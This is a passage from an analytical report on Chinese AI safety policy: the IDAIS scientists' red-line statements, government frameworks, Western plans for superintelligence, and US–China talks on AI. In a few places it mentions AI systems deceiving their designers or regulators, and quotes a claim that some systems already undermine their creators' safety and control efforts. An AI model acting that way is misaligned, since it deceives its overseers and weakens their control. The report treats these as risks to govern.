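- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross one of the other lines.

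The signatories wanted states to register large training runs as well as finished models, and to make access to the world market depend on meeting common standards. The line on self-improvement would still allow a laboratory to hand most of its research to AI if staff approved each step, which could bring about the acceleration that TC260 now warns of.

The Venice meeting of September 2024 focused on states. Its signatories called AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it and none can secure it alone. They asked for an international body to link national safety authorities, and for agreement on emergency measures, including registration and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response. Developers would have to convince their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. The scientists also proposed international funds for research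 into verification, or ways for one state to check what another state or a company claims about its AI.

The fourth meeting ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC there. Signatories of the meeting's statement asked developers to provide safety assurance, states to set verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, and funders to support research into systems that are safe by design. Most of the danger described in earlier statements lay in the future, but the signatories now noted that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). They included Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

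In London in April 2026, the subject changed from AI that escapes control to people who use AI for attacks. In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, the signatories forecast that groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

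The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay before release. They wanted a "legal compact" to set these thresholds because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. They considered delay most important for models with open weights, which cannot be recalled once released. They said developers should give trusted defenders early access to dangerous models, check the identity of other users, and filter hazardous biology out of the training data of open models. They also said states should require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and that the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

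Governments should find the London requests, except for the legal compact, easier to accept than the earlier ones. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, and protecting a power grid doesn't require a state to hold back its own companies.

### How the scientists reach the state

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association called in its founding document for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to talk to foreigners, and in 2025 it had no budget or dedicated staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China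 Serious About AI Safety?*. That year an official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that the government supported it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned world organisation in Shanghai would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

Personal access probably matters more. Xue led the expert committee that wrote China's AI governance principles in 2019, one of which is that AI should be safe and controllable. Fu was the first head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. That centre discussed the misuse of AI by non-state groups with the Brookings Institution in February 2026 and published a report on it in March, a month before the London meeting discussed the same subject. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who has not been prominent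 in the IDAIS meetings, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The preface to TC260's 2026 framework contains nearly the same idea.

The link between the scientists' statements and company policy is easier to document. DeepSeek's new policy refers to categories of red lines from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The head of Concordia AI and researchers from the laboratory signed the Shanghai statement.

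Chinese scientists also help set research priorities abroad. Xue and Zhang helped write the first Singapore Consensus, a list of open problems in AI safety that researchers from many countries drew up in 2025. Singapore convened a second meeting in May 2026, and the resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives more attention to agents and misuse. Governments can easily support such a list because it sets priorities for research without restricting what developers build.

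### Which demands became policy

The table compares the main requests in the five statements with Chinese policy at the end of 2026.

| What the scientists asked for | What China has done or proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines that no system may cross | TC260 names many of the same dangers, in guidance that binds nobody | Softened |
| Registration of advanced models and training runs | Companies must file public AI services, but not models in training | Partly adopted |
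| Proof of safety before release | Public services need a security assessment, which concentrates on content | Softened |
| Emergency preparedness | TC260 has issued guidelines for AI incidents, and the 2025 plan supports sharing information on threats | Adopted as guidance |
| Verification between states | The 2025 plan proposes that states recognise one another's safety assessments | Softened |
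| A third of research budgets for safety | The 2025 plan supports more safety research but sets no figure | Softened |
| Power to halt dangerous development | Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan provides for it | Left out |

Official policy and the scientists' statements differ more on verification than their similar wording suggests. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results, which requires trust. The scientists want methods that work without that trust.

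In Venice, the scientists also called AI safety a global public good. Premier Li Qiang used similar wording in 2025, but he said that AI itself should be an international public good. Li was arguing for spreading the technology, whereas the scientists' position could justify holding some of it back.

Some observers treat the scientists' statements as a sign of where policy is heading. The order of events partly supports this view. The scientists named self-replication and self-improvement as red lines in 2024, TC260 added preventing loss of control to its principles in 2025, and Xi used the term in 2026. But officials saw the same models misbehave and might have reached the same conclusion without any statement from Oxford or Venice.

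Others think the scientists speak for themselves while the state puts development first. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a way to go faster when he told the Davos forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot confidently accelerate without working brakes, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* placed the leadership somewhere in between, saying it has moved the subject much higher on the agenda but has not made up its mind.

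On this record, the scientists' statements have predicted fairly well which dangers Chinese officials will name next, but have poorly predicted the limits officials will place on developers. Within three years, China added concern about losing control of AI to its guidance, but it has not yet told any company at what point the company must stop.

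## How China's plan differs from Western plans for advanced AI

China's proposals deal with how states should govern and share AI as it spreads. No official Chinese document published so far appears to describe what should happen if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that it outperforms people at almost every mental task. Several Western authors have proposed plans for surviving the arrival of superintelligence, which describe what stable state the development of advanced AI should reach and how to get there. People in the field call such a plan an endgame or a theory of victory.

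### Five Western endgames

The United States government's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House published it in July 2025, three days before China published its thirteen points. It calls for cutting regulation, building data centres faster, selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and enforcing chip controls against rivals more strictly. In December 2025 the State Department added Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Members sign a nonbinding declaration, and the first funding round offers three agreements of at most $50 million each. Neither the Action Plan nor Pax Silica explains what the United States would do with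 superintelligence if it won.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer the benefits to any country that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same offer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still opposed selling chips to China, partly because a lead would give democracies time to build more carefully. He also worried more about abuses at home, and wanted firm bans on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens.

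In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage its effort, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The paper also proposes that states work together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The plan's weak point is that states would struggle to know when to strike, because a better training method can't be seen by satellite the way a missile silo can.

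The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, wants to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the proposed limit, since the model used 37 billion of its parameters on each of 14.8 trillion pieces of text, at about six operations per parameter each time. The *Statement on Superintelligence*,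 which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 with the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also calls for a ban but doesn't set out how it would work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

A joint laboratory would let work on advanced AI continue in one place. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a secure institution, funded jointly by member states, that alone could develop the most advanced AI. Members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, while narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, would stay legal. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this. Milder versions, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would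 pool research without shutting down competitors, so they would not end a race to build advanced AI.

| Plan | Who decides | What countries share | What it forbids | How anyone checks | What countries without leading AI firms get | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan | All states, by consensus, through the UN | Training, open models, "non-sensitive" technology | Interference abroad and exclusive blocs, but no level of capability | No inspection; states recognise each other's safety assessments | A vote, training and free models | Not stated, beyond wide use under human control |
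| American leadership | Washington and its companies, with partners | American chips, models and software, for sale | Advanced chips for rivals | Export enforcement | Access as customers and suppliers | Lasting American dominance |
| Entente | A coalition of democracies | Benefits of AI, for supporters | Key equipment for adversaries; AI repression at home | Export controls and intelligence | Benefits in return for support | Democracies lead and rivals stop competing |
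| Deterrence by sabotage | Each major power for itself | Measures against terrorist misuse | A bid for dominance | Spying, backed by the threat of attack | Some protection from misuse, little influence | A standoff that buys time |
| Verified halt | Treaty members, led by the US and China | Monitoring, and continued use of weaker AI | Large training runs and some research | Registered chips and inspections | Protection, and AI below the ceiling | No superintelligence until it is safe |
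| Joint laboratory | Member states | The laboratory's results | Advanced AI anywhere else | Members enforce a moratorium | A share of the benefits, if they join | One jointly controlled developer |

### A lead for one bloc

China rejects any order in which one country or bloc stays ahead and sets the terms. The plans for American leadership and for an entente both depend on such a lead, and in both China is the rival to be held back. A Chinese leader who accepted Amodei's offer would be conceding that lead.

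Amodei argues that a coalition with a year's lead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, while a developer with a close rival can't. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the usual Chinese reply in May 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai said that unless the two sides share guardrails, the harder each seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

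Who is right depends a good deal on whether the leader slows down. The American executive order of June 2026 offers little assurance of that. It gives federal agencies up to 30 days with advanced models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, as Tanner and colleagues report. Washington did delay the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer, which led Pax Silica's members to question whether they could count on access to American models at all.

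China's objection is also convenient, because China is behind in AI. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Beijing has not said it would refuse a lead if it gained one.

The halt and the joint laboratory would put both powers under the same rules, which addresses the complaint about blocs. But they conflict with another part of China's plan, the equal right of every state to develop AI. A country that had trained nothing before a halt began could train only weak models afterwards, and Chinese companies would have to stop publishing new open models like those that now give poor countries an alternative to American services.

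### Nothing to inspect

China's plan includes no way to verify that states comply. If two states agree to stay below some limit, each will want to know that the other is keeping to it, and a state that cannot check has a reason to cheat first.

MIRI's draft relies on monitoring hardware. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could trace them from the factory, count them on site and monitor what they compute. The method gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues would restrict that research too. Nobody has tried such a system between rival powers.

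China's plan sets no limit for inspectors to check. They would have something to check if the plan adopted the red lines that Chinese scientists signed at the IDAIS meetings.

The American government's plan has much the same gap. The Action Plan recommends exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which would help catch smugglers but would not show what anyone trains on them. On binding limits, the two governments' plans are closer to each other than either is to the halt or the joint laboratory.

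### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI, after two years without formal talks on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda, according to AI Safety in China.

On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported (Sedensky's *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides left chip export controls out of it. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the officials who attended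 were mainly those who negotiate tariffs.

After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither side has explained which incidents would call for a warning, as Berkowitz immediately noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

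The next round, due in November, was to cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight, Bessent said (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Xi and Trump did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump opposed global regulation. China's account of the meeting includes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That involvement could range from choosing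 each target to approving a system once a year.

A warning channel is still worth having, especially if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A prompt call might prevent retaliation, although the recipient would have to trust the caller's explanation.

China's bilateral talks with the United States are in tension with a plan in which all states decide. When a reporter asked in September whether the talks were a sufficient framework for global governance, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Chinese experts differ on the question. Cai insists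 that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a club of a few technological powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the means to push the world towards an effective framework. The think tank is probably right about the most dangerous systems, since the two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power.

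### Signing with both sides, or with neither

China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Companies signed alongside governments, which fits poorly with China's preference for decisions between states. But the United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, so China's absence does little to distinguish it from the West. China has also signed at least one text drafted by a Western government, Britain's 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

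Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later. It exports minerals that chipmakers need and has long borders with both China and Russia, so it benefits from good relations with all sides. It can belong to both groups because neither requires much of its members. Participants in a Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that Pax Silica lacked a public framework and that WAICO was more of an "optics exercise". They also feared that the two groups would split the debate into two camps. Kazakhstan's choice suggests that governments will avoid taking sides for as long as they can. They might have to choose if Washington made access to its chips conditional on staying out of Chinese projects, or if WAICO wrote standards that American equipment didn't meet.

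### Would China accept binding limits?

MIRI's treaty needs China, and MIRI thinks China might be willing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that nobody deals with. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the Council that AI could cause human extinction.

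Nearly all of this evidence consists of statements rather than actions. Many come from scientists who cannot commit the state. The memo also cites China's 2023 support for discussing an international institution, but Xi did not renew that support in Shanghai in 2026. The one specific restriction on the list is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. China gave up little by agreeing to this, and nobody verifies compliance.

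Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, looks at China's conduct and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May summit, he recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites China's poor record on arms control, its smuggling of chips and its copying of American models. He thinks Beijing fears falling behind more than it fears dangerous AI, and will accept limits only when it can no longer hope to catch up. He would therefore limit any talks to safety and tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

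Conduct is better evidence than speeches, but McGuire's examples are also selective. He calls any agreement "impossible to verify" without discussing chip inspections. China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, which shows that it can accept intrusive checks when the rules bind other powers equally. In September 2026 it also agreed to an incident channel although chip controls were not up for negotiation, which is hard to explain if it wants talks only to obtain technology. Arms control since then supports McGuire better, because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but reached no new agreement to limit weapons.

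One problem with his remedy is that a larger lead would give the United States less reason to accept the limits on itself that he expects China to bargain for. The lead is also shrinking, which works against his remedy. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones in December, though Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Former American officials argue for talks on different grounds, saying that dialogue lets Washington see China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

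MIRI has shown that Chinese officials publicly acknowledge the danger. McGuire's argument about the present is stronger, because nothing China has signed would make it give up a capability it wants. No one has tested whether China would give one up under a treaty with inspections that also bound the United States, because Washington has never offered one.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk in May that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain. He would start with technical talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities, because Chinese developers do far less of this testing than American ones. Even these talks would be delicate, because a team that learns to measure an ability may also learn to build it.
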